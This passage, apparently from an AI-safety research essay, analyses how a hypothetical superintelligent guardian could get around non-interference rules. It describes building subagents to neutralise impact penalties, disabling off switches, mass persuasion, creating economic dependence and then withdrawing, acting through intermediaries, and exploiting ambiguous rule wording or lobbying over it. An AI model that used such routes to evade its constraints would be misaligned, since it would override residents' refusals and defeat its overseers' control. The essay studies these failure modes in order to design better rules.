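A flood warning reaches the residents through their eyes and ears, so it is part of P and adds nothing to infiltration. The injection counts as infiltration because it puts a drug into the blood by another route. The formula also doesn't include anyone's preferences. Critch, as Lakin quotes him, treats boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences".

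The broadcast campaign also has zero infiltration, and so would a campaign of lies. If the guardian falsely announced that the water was contaminated and that its treatment was the antidote, the residents' decisions would follow from what they had heard. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Lakin's shorter exposition of the theory, made a similar point, remarking that it doesn't help people much to know that an attacker can reach them only through their senses.

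On the other hand, a radio transmitter that warmed the residents' bodies by a millionth of a degree would cause some infiltration, because their senses would not register it. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks similar questions about exhaled carbon dioxide and a little ethanol. A usable rule would have to tolerate small amounts, so its condition would be W(p) ≤ c instead of W(p) = 0. The guardian would then use the whole allowance on whatever infiltration gained the most life-years.

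*Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) gives a further reason to expect some leakage. It replaces the all-or-nothing boundary with a density between 0 and 1 that varies from place to place. It builds on Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory of how living systems perceive and act, and argues that the theory's main components make sense only where the density is below 1, since a perfectly sealed organism would not perceive anything.

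However, small intrusions may not get small scores. *The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt, 2025) examines conditional mutual information when one variable follows deterministically from the other two. In many such systems its value is either zero or infinite, so the radio signal could score as high as a bullet. Critch allows for chance in how the world develops, which can keep the scores finite, but a resident's score then depends partly on how much randomness the model contains or how coarsely someone measures her. The formula also has the same fault as plain mutual information. If the model already assigns probability 1 to an injection at noon, the state of the environment adds no information, and infiltration is zero.

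The length of a time step also matters, although Critch doesn't consider it crucial. Suppose a needle takes 20 milliseconds to pass through the skin. With one-second steps, the needle is in the environment at one step and the drug is in the blood at the next, so there is infiltration. With one-millisecond steps, the needle is in the skin for about twenty steps before it reaches anything deeper. Skin is a sense organ, so a drafter might well include it in P. If you already know there is a needle in the skin, observing the rest of the world adds very little information about the blood a millisecond later, so infiltration falls almost to zero. The drafters would have to choose a time step and a boundary thickness, and a guardian would look for injuries that don't count as infiltration under those choices.

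Scott Garrabrant, whose theory of Cartesian frames Critch compares with his own, has doubts about splitting the boundary into active and passive parts. He expects some features to be controlled by both the inside and the outside, or by neither. Critch proposes to settle this with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among joint contributors. In the airborne release, a resident controls when she breathes, but the air around her determines what she breathes in. If the lining of her lungs belongs to the passive part, P, the release reaches her by an approved route, just as a sound would.

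### Crossing and violating a boundary

Critch distinguishes between crossing a boundary and violating it. His example is a pair of single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each follows a decision rule, a function that maps its present viscera, actions and perceptions to probabilities for its next viscera and actions. If Bailey's decision rule keeps working and leads Bailey to open up, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

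The infiltration formula can't make this distinction by itself. Critch shows that a decision rule describes an organism perfectly only if infiltration is zero, since the rule doesn't directly account for the environment. Foreign DNA can raise infiltration whether or not Bailey welcomed it. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a violation as any infiltration across a human's boundary, so surgery always counts as one. To make the distinction, the drafters would need a model of how each resident makes decisions and a test of whether an intrusion left that process working.

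### Demski's objection about things that move

A more basic objection is that Markov blankets cannot be used to track anything that moves. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes whatever is inside it statistically independent of whatever is outside. Critch describes his boundary as an approximate, directed version of one.

*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a summary by Lakin, illustrates the objection with a grasshopper. Suppose each variable in a model describes one small region of space at one time, and the grasshopper may jump left or right depending on what it senses. The blanket must be a fixed set of these variables, so it will contain some empty air if it includes both possible landing places, and will leave out the grasshopper after the jump if it includes only the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be.

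Demski, in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat and adds that knowing which way the grasshopper jumped doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the model before anyone assigns values to its variables. One could instead build the model with a variable for "the grasshopper", wherever it is, but that requires having already found the grasshopper, which is what the blanket was supposed to do.

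A commenter replied that this applies only to blankets cut directly out of a network of variables. In general, a blanket can be any quantity that makes the inside and the outside independent, such as the temperature of a person's skin, wherever the skin is. Another commenter pointed out that Critch already defines the boundary as a function of the state of the world, so it can move. Demski accepted that he had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must fit neatly into a causal model, and the post now has a note saying so. He still worried that dropping this assumption might also mean dropping cause and effect, which Critch needs to tell inputs from outputs.

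The reply saves the definition but also shows that it is incomplete. Critch's formula can measure infiltration only after someone provides the function that picks out a resident's skin from a complete description of the world. Lakin suggests that an AI might find people's boundaries by causal discovery, which means inferring from data what affects what. He reports that a researcher in the field thought this was possible. If the guardian found the boundaries this way, it would be drawing the ones that restrict it.

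### Comparison with a baseline

A fourth approach looks at how the world ends up and disregards the route. Researchers developed it for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible, because they wanted to stop agents from causing damage that the reward doesn't mention. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at every step

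reward − β · d(s; s′),

where s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d is the distance between them and β is the weight of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to an outright ban because a ban on irreversible changes would prevent a robot from breaking eggs for an omelette.

Their measure of distance is called relative reachability. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't. (A second version gives a lower value the longer the journey takes.) Then

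d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Under this definition, interference is the share of possible states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can. Breaking a vase counts because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact.

Krakovna and her colleagues tested several baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The robot's task is to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast with or without touching the dish. If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, the person's meal counts as a loss because eating the sushi can't be undone, so the robot takes the dish off the belt.

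One remedy is to compare the world with what it would have been like if the robot had never done anything. In that world the person eats the sushi, so the robot leaves the dish alone. But in another test the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns its reward by taking the vase off. The rescued vase would otherwise have been in pieces, and the robot incurs a penalty for this difference at every step. It therefore collects the reward, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break.

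With the third baseline, stepwise inaction, the robot compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. It receives one penalty for rescuing the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue.

| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | Takes the person's food | Rescues the vase |
| The world if the robot had never acted | Leaves the food | Rescues the vase, then breaks it |
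| The world if the robot skips this one step | Leaves the food | Rescues the vase |

*Results for relative reachability in the version that takes travel time into account.*

The same mistakes would be worse in a guardian. If its baseline were the domain's state on the first day, it would have a reason to stop the residents from building roads or changing their laws. If the baseline were a world without a guardian, and an exception allowed it to save people from a massacre, it would incur a penalty for as long as those people stayed alive.

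Stepwise inaction also has a loophole, which Krakovna and her colleagues illustrate with a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing for a moment, the car crashes, so the baseline always includes a crash and the driver incurs no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Suppose the guardian runs the waterworks and the pumps stop whenever it does nothing. It incurs no penalty for turning them off, because an action with the same effect as doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. This is the scenario from the comment about an AI that takes over the economy and then stops maintaining it.

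### How large a penalty has to be

Relative reachability also gives strange results when there are many people. Suppose that the treatment is permanent and that a state of the world is a list of which residents have had it. Treating one resident puts half of all possible lists out of reach, namely those on which she is untreated. Treating a second removes half of the remainder, and treating k residents gives

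d = 1 − (1/2)^k.

The first ten residents treated account for 99.9% of the largest possible penalty, and the other 999,990 account for the remaining 0.1%. With β at 1,000 life-years, the guardian won't treat a single resident, because the penalty is 500 life-years and the gain is only ten. But it will treat everyone in one night, which gains 10 million life-years for a penalty of just under 1,000. β would have to exceed 10 million to prevent mass treatment.

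As a possible correction, Krakovna and her colleagues mention giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback. The measure would then depend on what people care about. Krakovna accepted this in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and neutral about values. So a drafter who turned to impact measures to avoid defining what matters to the residents would probably have to define it anyway.

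Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a related penalty, attainable utility preservation. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals. Let Q_i(s, a) be the best score that the agent could still achieve on the i-th goal after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

divided by a scaling factor such as the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅). An agent pays whenever it becomes more or less able to pursue these other goals. Surprisingly, the goals don't have to be well chosen. In one of the grid worlds, five goals generated at random were enough to stop the robot from pushing a crate into a corner it couldn't get it out of.

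Harm that arrives late is harder to penalize. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the robot will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, the two look nearly the same, because it could still disable the switch after waiting. The penalty is then 1, but it would be 250 if the robot compared disabling the switch with being switched off. Their basic learning agent failed this test. Looking further ahead helps, and their planning agents looked nine steps ahead. But a guardian could still prefer plans whose effects come after the last step the penalty covers.

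*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces Turner's Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the weight of the penalty during operation, using a statistical technique called conformal calibration. This guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Such a limit would be an advance for a system that makes many small mistakes, but it wouldn't prevent a guardian's first mistake, which might affect a million people.

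Impact measures also disregard consent. Treating a volunteer changes the world in the same way as treating someone who refused, so it incurs the same penalty.

### Armstrong's subagent

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong explains a way he found around Turner's penalty. The penalty depends only on what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent can build a subagent, a second machine that has the same aim but isn't subject to the penalty.

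Suppose a guardian that did nothing could score 50 on some auxiliary goal. With a powerful subagent serving it, the guardian could score 1,000, and the penalty would reflect the difference of 950. But the subagent can hold the guardian down to exactly 50. The guardian can then achieve no more than if it had done nothing, so the penalty is close to zero while the subagent treats a million people. Armstrong's *Appendix* adds that the subagent can also promise to do something if the guardian ever asks, which it never does. Because the guardian could ask, the promise still affects the calculation of what it could achieve, giving the subagent another way to adjust the guardian's score.

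Armstrong's summary, *Subagents and impact measures*, shows that an agent can use a subagent to become stronger than the penalty was supposed to permit, but not weaker. He concludes that attainable utility preservation, which penalizes gains as well as losses, is probably vulnerable and that the subagent would neutralize most of the penalty. Relative reachability is not vulnerable, because it penalizes only losses.

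Turner and colleagues penalized gains as well as losses because avoiding a shutdown makes an agent more capable than it would otherwise have been. Krakovna and her colleagues tested this with a baseline in which the agent never acts. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the off switch, and those penalized for gains too left it alone. Penalizing only losses would therefore give the drafters a guardian that resists shutdown, while penalizing gains too would give them one that works through a subagent.

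One could add a clause that counts any machine the guardian builds as part of the guardian. This would deal with the simplest case but raise the question of whether a company the guardian advises, or a person it pays, is also part of the guardian.

### Coercion, consent and domination

Political philosophers and lawyers usually start with what people have chosen. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin described coercion as other people's deliberate interference where a person could otherwise act. Locking someone in a room is therefore coercion, while a natural limit such as being unable to fly is not. Berlin also warned against rulers who claim to know what their subjects' "real" selves want and force them to do it in the name of freedom. The guardian could easily make such a claim, saying that the residents would accept the treatment if they understood it properly and that injecting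 them merely carries out their true wishes. A rule based on Berlin's idea would protect the residents' actual refusal.

International law has a test for when one state unlawfully intervenes in another's affairs. The International Court of Justice applied it in 1986 to Nicaragua's complaint against the United States. An intervention is unlawful if it concerns a matter that the target state may decide freely, such as its political or economic system, and uses coercion to influence that decision. The Court held that the United States had broken this rule by arming and training the contra rebels.

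The United States had also stopped its economic aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90% and imposed a trade embargo. The Court did not regard these measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, although it found that the embargo violated a treaty between the two countries. At least on a narrow reading of coercion, this definition would therefore permit a guardian to harm the residents by refusing to sell them medicines until they accepted the treatment, and the guardian could cite the ruling as precedent.

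The airborne release is also an awkward case, because coercion usually means pressure on someone's choice, and the release bypasses that choice without pressuring anyone. To cover it, the drafters could forbid any treatment without the recipient's consent.

In Dalrymple's surgeon example, Critch's distinction between crossing and violating also gives the right verdict when the patient consents to the operation. But she can't decide anything under anaesthetic, so the rule has to let her earlier consent stand. The same rule forbids the guardian to save a resident who is found unconscious after an accident and never gave consent. Hospitals deal with this by presuming consent in an emergency. A guardian allowed to do the same would have a strong incentive to influence what counts as an emergency. If it needed actual consent, it would have a strong incentive to persuade people to give it.

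The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that interference isn't the only threat to freedom. A slave whose master is kind and never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time. Pettit calls this domination, the capacity to interfere in someone's choices on an arbitrary basis. By this standard, a guardian that could treat a million people overnight, and refrains only because of its own rule, arguably dominates the residents even if it never interferes.

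This makes domination hard to use as W. An interference measure scores plans, and a guardian that dominates by being powerful would score above zero even if its plan was to do nothing. Pettit would address this by giving the people subject to a power effective control over it, for instance by letting the residents overrule the guardian or shut it down. If a majority then used this control to order treatment for the minority who refused, the treatment would not count as domination under Pettit's theory merely because it was compulsory. It would depend on whether the minority had a fair chance to contest the order.

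Dalrymple did not expect a single idea to cover all of this, and he divided his goal into harm, autonomy and cooperation, a division he took from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. A drafter could likewise adopt several measures and forbid any plan that scores above zero on any of them. An interfering plan would then get through only if every measure missed it. But the combined rule would also forbid every harmless act that any of its measures forbids. If it included noninterference in the computer scientists' sense, the guardian could not warn anyone about a flood.

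## Influence the rule permits

If residents want the guardian to warn them about approaching floods, the rule must allow it some influence within the protected domain, and the guardian can use that influence for its own aim. In the invented case, it gains ten life-years for every resident who stops refusing the treatment. It can try to change their minds through conversation, trade, other people or machines, and the air and markets it shares with them. It can also stop doing something they have come to need.

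### Information and persuasion

The guardian could give every resident a free, always-available medical adviser that mentions the treatment whenever the person seems receptive. A rule based on Critch's boundaries permits this because speech reaches people through their senses, and a rule against coercion permits it because the adviser doesn't force anyone. A resident who then asks for the treatment has consented to it.

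*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent AI models with people skilled at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

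| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an earlier persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

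In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. People drafting a non-interference rule could impose a similar limit. The guardian could still hold a million conversations at once, each as persuasive as a champion debater's, and the limit would also delay urgent answers, such as a reply to a resident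 with chest pains.

A ban on lying might limit the guardian's influence less than the drafters hope. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. A truthful guardian could therefore probably persuade nearly as well by selecting true claims that favour the treatment. The drafters also could not easily permit information while forbidding persuasion, because in the policy experiments the researchers instructed the AI to persuade by providing information.

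When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they found no effect on a new donation after four and a half months. This fading would help residents who had to keep agreeing to something, but the guardian needs each resident to agree only once, and it can offer the injection at the end of the conversation.

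These results are weak evidence about a superintelligence. They come from paid volunteers, each in a single conversation with a stranger about policies or £1. People may be much harder to persuade about what goes into their own bodies. But the guardian could talk to the same person for years, and the experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. If the advantage depends on volume, it may level off because people can read only so much, though a more intelligent system might find methods that don't depend on volume.

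### Accepting no input

If a superintelligence can control someone through the permitted channel, closing all the others achieves little. The commenter who raised this objection on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* concluded that people might have to live inside a "blind computation", a sealed program that contains only safe things and takes no input, until they are ready for contact. A later reply in the same discussion explains that humans don't understand their own minds well enough to rule out some input that would take them over.

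Sealing themselves in would cut the residents off from outside news, trade and perhaps the view of the sky, and it might not protect them. The commenter points out that people can also harm themselves with ideas they arrive at by wondering what is out there, much as someone could write a virus for their own computer from clues and guesses. A sealed computer also keeps running only if whoever is outside leaves it alone, so the residents would still depend on the guardian's restraint, which they had sealed themselves in to avoid.

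The argument assumes that some message would reliably control a person. A 13-point shift that mostly disappears within a year is far from reliable control, although it doesn't show what a superintelligence could do. There are also options between free conversation and silence. If the guardian could send only one of four agreed signals a day, such as "flood" or "all clear", it would send two bits a day, or 730 a year, about as much as 91 typed characters. It could hardly argue for a treatment that way, but it could still raise a false alarm, and the residents would have to do without its medical advice.

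### Trade that creates dependence

Suppose growing a week's food for one resident inside the domain costs ten dollars, and the guardian sells the same food for six. Almost everyone buys from the guardian, and the farms close. A refusal to sell would have cost each resident four dollars a week while the farms were open, but now it would leave residents without food until they rebuilt the farms. The guardian can now offer the old price to anyone who takes the treatment and charge everyone else double.

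A rule against force would not prohibit this, because every purchase was voluntary. A rule against coercion might forbid the final offer, but it might not if coercion is read as narrowly as the International Court of Justice read it when considering the American embargo. The residents also did not agree to become dependent. Each of them accounted for a millionth of the demand and could correctly say that their own purchases wouldn't close a farm.

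In this example, a ban on trade would cost the residents 208 million dollars a year, and they would lose any medicines they can't make. They could avoid most of that loss by paying to keep some farms open, as many countries do. But this works only for dependence they notice in time. For example, they might keep the farms open but overlook that only the guardian can repair the tractors.

### Human and machine intermediaries

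If the rule forbids the guardian to persuade or sell, someone else can do it instead. Kovarik and colleagues examine an argument that an agent could get around a restriction by using people, organizations or successor machines, among other means. According to that argument, a capable agent could micromanage people to get quite precise results and could also use economic pressures.

The guardian might fund a nursing school outside the domain. Some of the domain's residents train there, learn about the treatment from teachers who believe in it, and recommend it to patients when they go home. No one has lied or taken an order. The guardian could also license software to an advertising company, or build a separate machine with the same aim, like the subagent that got around Turner's penalty.

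Intermediaries can even make the rule work against the people it protects. Suppose 55% of the residents come to favour the treatment and elect a council that makes it compulsory for the other 450,000. The rule binds only the guardian, so the council has not broken it. If someone asked the guardian to stop the council, the guardian could truthfully answer that the rule forbids it from interfering in the residents' politics.

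The drafters could forbid the guardian from influencing the domain through anyone it pays or instructs, but the guardian could then help people who would have promoted the treatment anyway. A rule that also covered this help would have to ban every indirect effect, and a doctor in the domain could then not use any research the guardian had published.

These routes would be hard to find by testing the rule in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues note that a model of this danger must contain other agents or optimizing processes that respond flexibly to what the AI does. The characters in the computer game *The Sims* are too inflexible for this. A rule that worked in a simulated town of such characters might fail in a town where people can start a business or run for mayor.

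### Air, orbit and prices

The guardian can change the surroundings it shares with the residents without anyone's cooperation. Kovarik and colleagues examine the premise that an agent with a badly specified goal has reason to disrupt its environment, because it can use almost anything there as a resource. For instance, solar collectors in orbit might block some of the domain's sunlight. A rule that covers only the guardian's actions inside the border would permit this even if the harvest failed.

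The guardian could also influence residents less visibly, by changing prices. Suppose their usual heart medicine contains a rare ingredient, and the guardian buys most of the world's supply for a factory on another continent. The medicine becomes ten times as expensive, while the treatment, which also protects the heart, remains free. The guardian has made an ordinary purchase from a willing seller, far outside the domain.

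For sunlight, air and water, the drafters could specify a range within which each must stay. The residents would lose little, since they rarely benefit from changes to their sunlight, but the rule would protect only what was on the list. Prices are harder to restrict this way because any large buyer or seller moves them. A guardian forbidden to affect prices in the domain could hardly trade with anyone, and the residents would lose any lower prices its trade would have brought.

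Financial market law deals with this partly by looking at purpose. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the example of an asset's price, which an agent may affect but may not be allowed to influence deliberately, since that could be market manipulation. To apply the same test to the guardian, someone would have to find out why it bought the ingredient, and the guardian does have a factory that uses it.

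### Running the economy and then stopping

Dependence can be dangerous even if the guardian never makes a demand. For example, an AI could run the whole economy until people cannot manage without it, and then stop. This case comes from a discussion attached to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a critique of Dalrymple's conjecture about boundary violations. The critic believes that no finite list of duties could keep humanity safe.

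Most rules list things the guardian may not do, so they allow inaction. The stepwise inaction baseline has the same gap. The guardian in the invented case would not let everyone die, because it wants them to live long, but it could stop making the older medicines that compete with the treatment. A guardian that wanted the residents' land would have a reason to stop all its work.

The reply in the discussion is that breaking a promise of support is a kind of theft, because people plan around promises. If Alice promises to help Bob, he arranges his life around her help, and she takes something from him if she withdraws it on terms they never agreed to. But Bob might rely on Alice just as heavily if she had helped him every day for thirty years without promising anything. The same reasoning therefore supports a broader rule that the guardian may not withdraw anything the residents have come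 to rely on.

Under that rule, the guardian would have to run the waterworks forever, so it would always have a legitimate reason to be in the domain. It might also refuse to start anything useful because it could never stop. Requiring long notice would be less restrictive. If training new engineers takes five years and the guardian must give ten years' notice, the residents have time to take over, provided someone still knows enough to teach them. If only the guardian does, the residents would depend on it to learn how to replace it. Keeping some engineers in practice throughout would be safer, though automation would then save less labour.

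### Whether any action is neutral

If omissions can harm the residents as much as actions, then arguably the guardian cannot leave them alone at all. A guardian with good foresight can predict how their lives will go under each of its plans, including doing nothing, so whichever plan it carries out, it chooses one of their possible futures. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) makes a modest version of this point about the systems that select what people see online. Any such system influences its users, so a company that chooses one is also choosing, knowingly or not, how its users will change.

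The argument shows that a rule can't forbid every foreseeable effect, because it would then forbid inaction too. It doesn't show that all plans are equally manipulative. Suppose the guardian has 99 designs for a factory outside the domain, all equally good as factories. Through their side effects on news, jobs and prices, each would lead some share of the residents to ask for the treatment, and these shares are spread evenly at random between 0 and 40%. A guardian that ignores these effects when choosing a design will on average cause 20% of residents, or 200,000, to ask for the treatment. If it predicts them perfectly and picks the highest, the expected share is

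40% × 99/100 = 39.6%,

or 396,000 residents. Both guardians foresee what will happen and both build an ordinary factory, but only the second has used its choice to steer the residents. With poorer forecasts its advantage would shrink, and with forecasts no better than chance it would vanish. An inspector who looked only at the factory could not tell which guardian had built it.

### Removing the incentive to steer

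Farquhar and colleagues propose a way of building an agent that would behave like the first guardian. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to cause harm by changing it on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. Let Z(p) be the state of the delicate part if the agent carries out plan p. An ordinary agent picks the plan with the highest

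V(p, Z(p)).

Theirs picks the plan with the highest

V(p, Z(p₀)),

where p₀ is a default plan, such as doing nothing. It evaluates each plan as if the delicate part had followed its natural course. This is a path-specific objective, because it counts only the effects that reach the goal without passing through Z.

In the simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates as if the person would still be on the path after a push, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

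If the residents' attitudes are delicate, the guardian calculates that the broadcast campaign gains nothing instead of 7 million life-years, because nobody would have asked for the treatment under the default plan. The guardian also has no reason to choose a factory design for its effect on attitudes, so the expected share of residents who ask for the treatment drops from 39.6% back to 20%.

The guardian's influence doesn't drop to zero, because the factory still has side effects, though the guardian no longer selects for them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They often prefer removing the incentive, since nobody should want a machine that prevents people from being convinced by a good argument.

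However, if all the residents' beliefs are delicate, the guardian has no reason to send a flood warning, although it is allowed to. A warning saves lives by changing what people believe, and the guardian calculates as if nobody had heard it. To give it a reason to warn people, the drafters would have to exclude beliefs about floods from Z and leave beliefs about the treatment in. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

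The calculation is also hard to check because it concerns a world that doesn't exist, in which the guardian runs its campaign but the residents think as they would have without it. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't, in general, measure these effects beyond a single time step. Someone has to estimate them by simulation or with further assumptions, and here that means predicting what a million people would have come to think without the guardian.

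### Recommenders that change their users

Krueger and colleagues tested some of these ideas on a simulated recommender system. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever topics the system showed them, and those who liked its suggestions came back more often. The researchers scored the system only on how accurately it predicted clicks. When they trained 20 copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with the best, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further than under ordinary training. The goal was the same, but the new procedure could reward copies whose earlier suggestions had made users easier to predict. Because the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the experiment shows how training can exploit such a tendency but doesn't measure how strong it is in real people.

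Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation, treating the users' interests as delicate. The drift slowed with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but it continued. An accurate system shows people what they already like, which in this simulation makes them like it more, and even random suggestions caused some drift. A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it seldom do harm. For example, requiring users to type a project's name before deleting it prevents accidental deletion but wouldn't stop a saboteur. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to change the delicate part deliberately, but something else has to prevent accidental harm.

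Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people are influenced from many directions. This would be less true of residents who got most of their news, food and medicine from one guardian. Side effects can also accumulate in one direction. Good medical advice, given for its own sake, might make the residents trust the guardian a little more each year until they accepted the treatment on the guardian's word.

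Carroll and Dragan's team tried to predict such changes before deployment. They trained a model on simulated users' past choices to forecast how preferences would develop under a new recommender. In a simulation designed so that manipulating users would increase engagement, a recommender that maximized long-term engagement pushed users strongly towards one set of preferences, and one that maximized short-term engagement did so less strongly. When the researchers also rewarded the long-term recommender for suiting users' original preferences and those they would have developed under random recommendations, the shift was much smaller, but its engagement score fell from 7.49 to 5.28.

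In a later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, compare eight ways for an AI to decide which of a person's changing preferences to serve. One of them, which they consider similar to the approach of Farquhar and colleagues, judges plans by the preferences people would have had without the AI. This can still lead to unwanted influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he isn't pursuing it. The AI should encourage him, because he would have this ambition without its influence. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because he would still want to be a poet if it had left him alone.

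Another of the eight requires that people's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI. This prevents influence by definition, but in most of the examples doing nothing was the only plan that qualified as optimal. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that influence can be the main reason for using a system, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

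## Changing what the rule is taken to mean

A guardian could persuade residents to ask for the treatment, which would leave the rule's meaning unchanged. It could also try to change how the rule is interpreted, so that injecting people who refuse no longer counts as interference. If it succeeded, it would gain all 10 million life-years without any change to the rule's text.

### Open texture

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it also covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". He thought no drafter could avoid it, because people who make rules can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they would want in the cases they miss. Someone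 who bans vehicles to keep a park peaceful may never have asked whether peace matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so whoever applies the rule has to decide that when a child brings one.

Even the measure the rule's authors had in mind, M(p), has no settled value for a kind of plan they never considered. They would have to choose a value, and their choice might depend on who explained the plan to them.

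The guardian can exploit open texture without influencing anyone. Suppose the rule protects "residents", and 20,000 of them are abroad on a given day. The guardian could take "resident" to mean someone present in the domain and inject these travellers in their hotels, gaining 200,000 life-years. It could instead lobby the office that keeps the register of residents to remove anyone who travels often. Lobbying influences whoever settles the meaning, and it can work even if the original text was clear.

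*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction. An agent games a reward function if it collects reward the designers didn't intend, and tampers if it interferes with the process that produces the reward.

To write the difference down, let r be a reading of the rule and W(p; r) the score of plan p under that reading. Lobbying changes which r is in force. A guardian that exploits ambiguity picks whichever r suits the plan, so the rule forbids only those plans for which

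min over r of W(p; r) > 0.

Suppose "interfere" could mean either touching someone or overriding a refusal. The airborne release involves no touching, and injecting a newborn overrides no refusal, since the baby has refused nothing. If the guardian can switch between readings, it can do both, although each reading alone would allow only one.

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being. The Machines that run the world's economy come to read it as a ban on harming humanity, and they arrange small economic setbacks that reduce their opponents' influence. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov's robots openly adopt this reading as the Zeroth Law, which overrides the First. A guardian that took "the residents" to mean the population as a whole could likewise force the treatment on some of them to benefit the rest.

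### Loopholes in the laboratory

During the Russian revolution of 1917, officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march by several thousand mill-workers. The cavalry formed a barrier but kept still while the marchers ducked under the horses. *Loopholes* (Bridgers, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce three studies of intentional misunderstanding. The studies found that people exploit loopholes mostly when dealing with equals or superiors, and that observers reliably distinguish this behavior from both obedience and refusal. People expect it most when the two sides' goals conflict and refusing would have bad consequences. A guardian with its own aim and a rule it cannot break meets both conditions.

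Children start using loopholes at around age five or six, according to *Learning Loopholes*, which covers four studies with 733 participants. Children in those studies expected a loophole to get them into less trouble than disobedience. In *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021), 260 parents reported on 425 children, and their answers showed that loophole use was frequent and varied.

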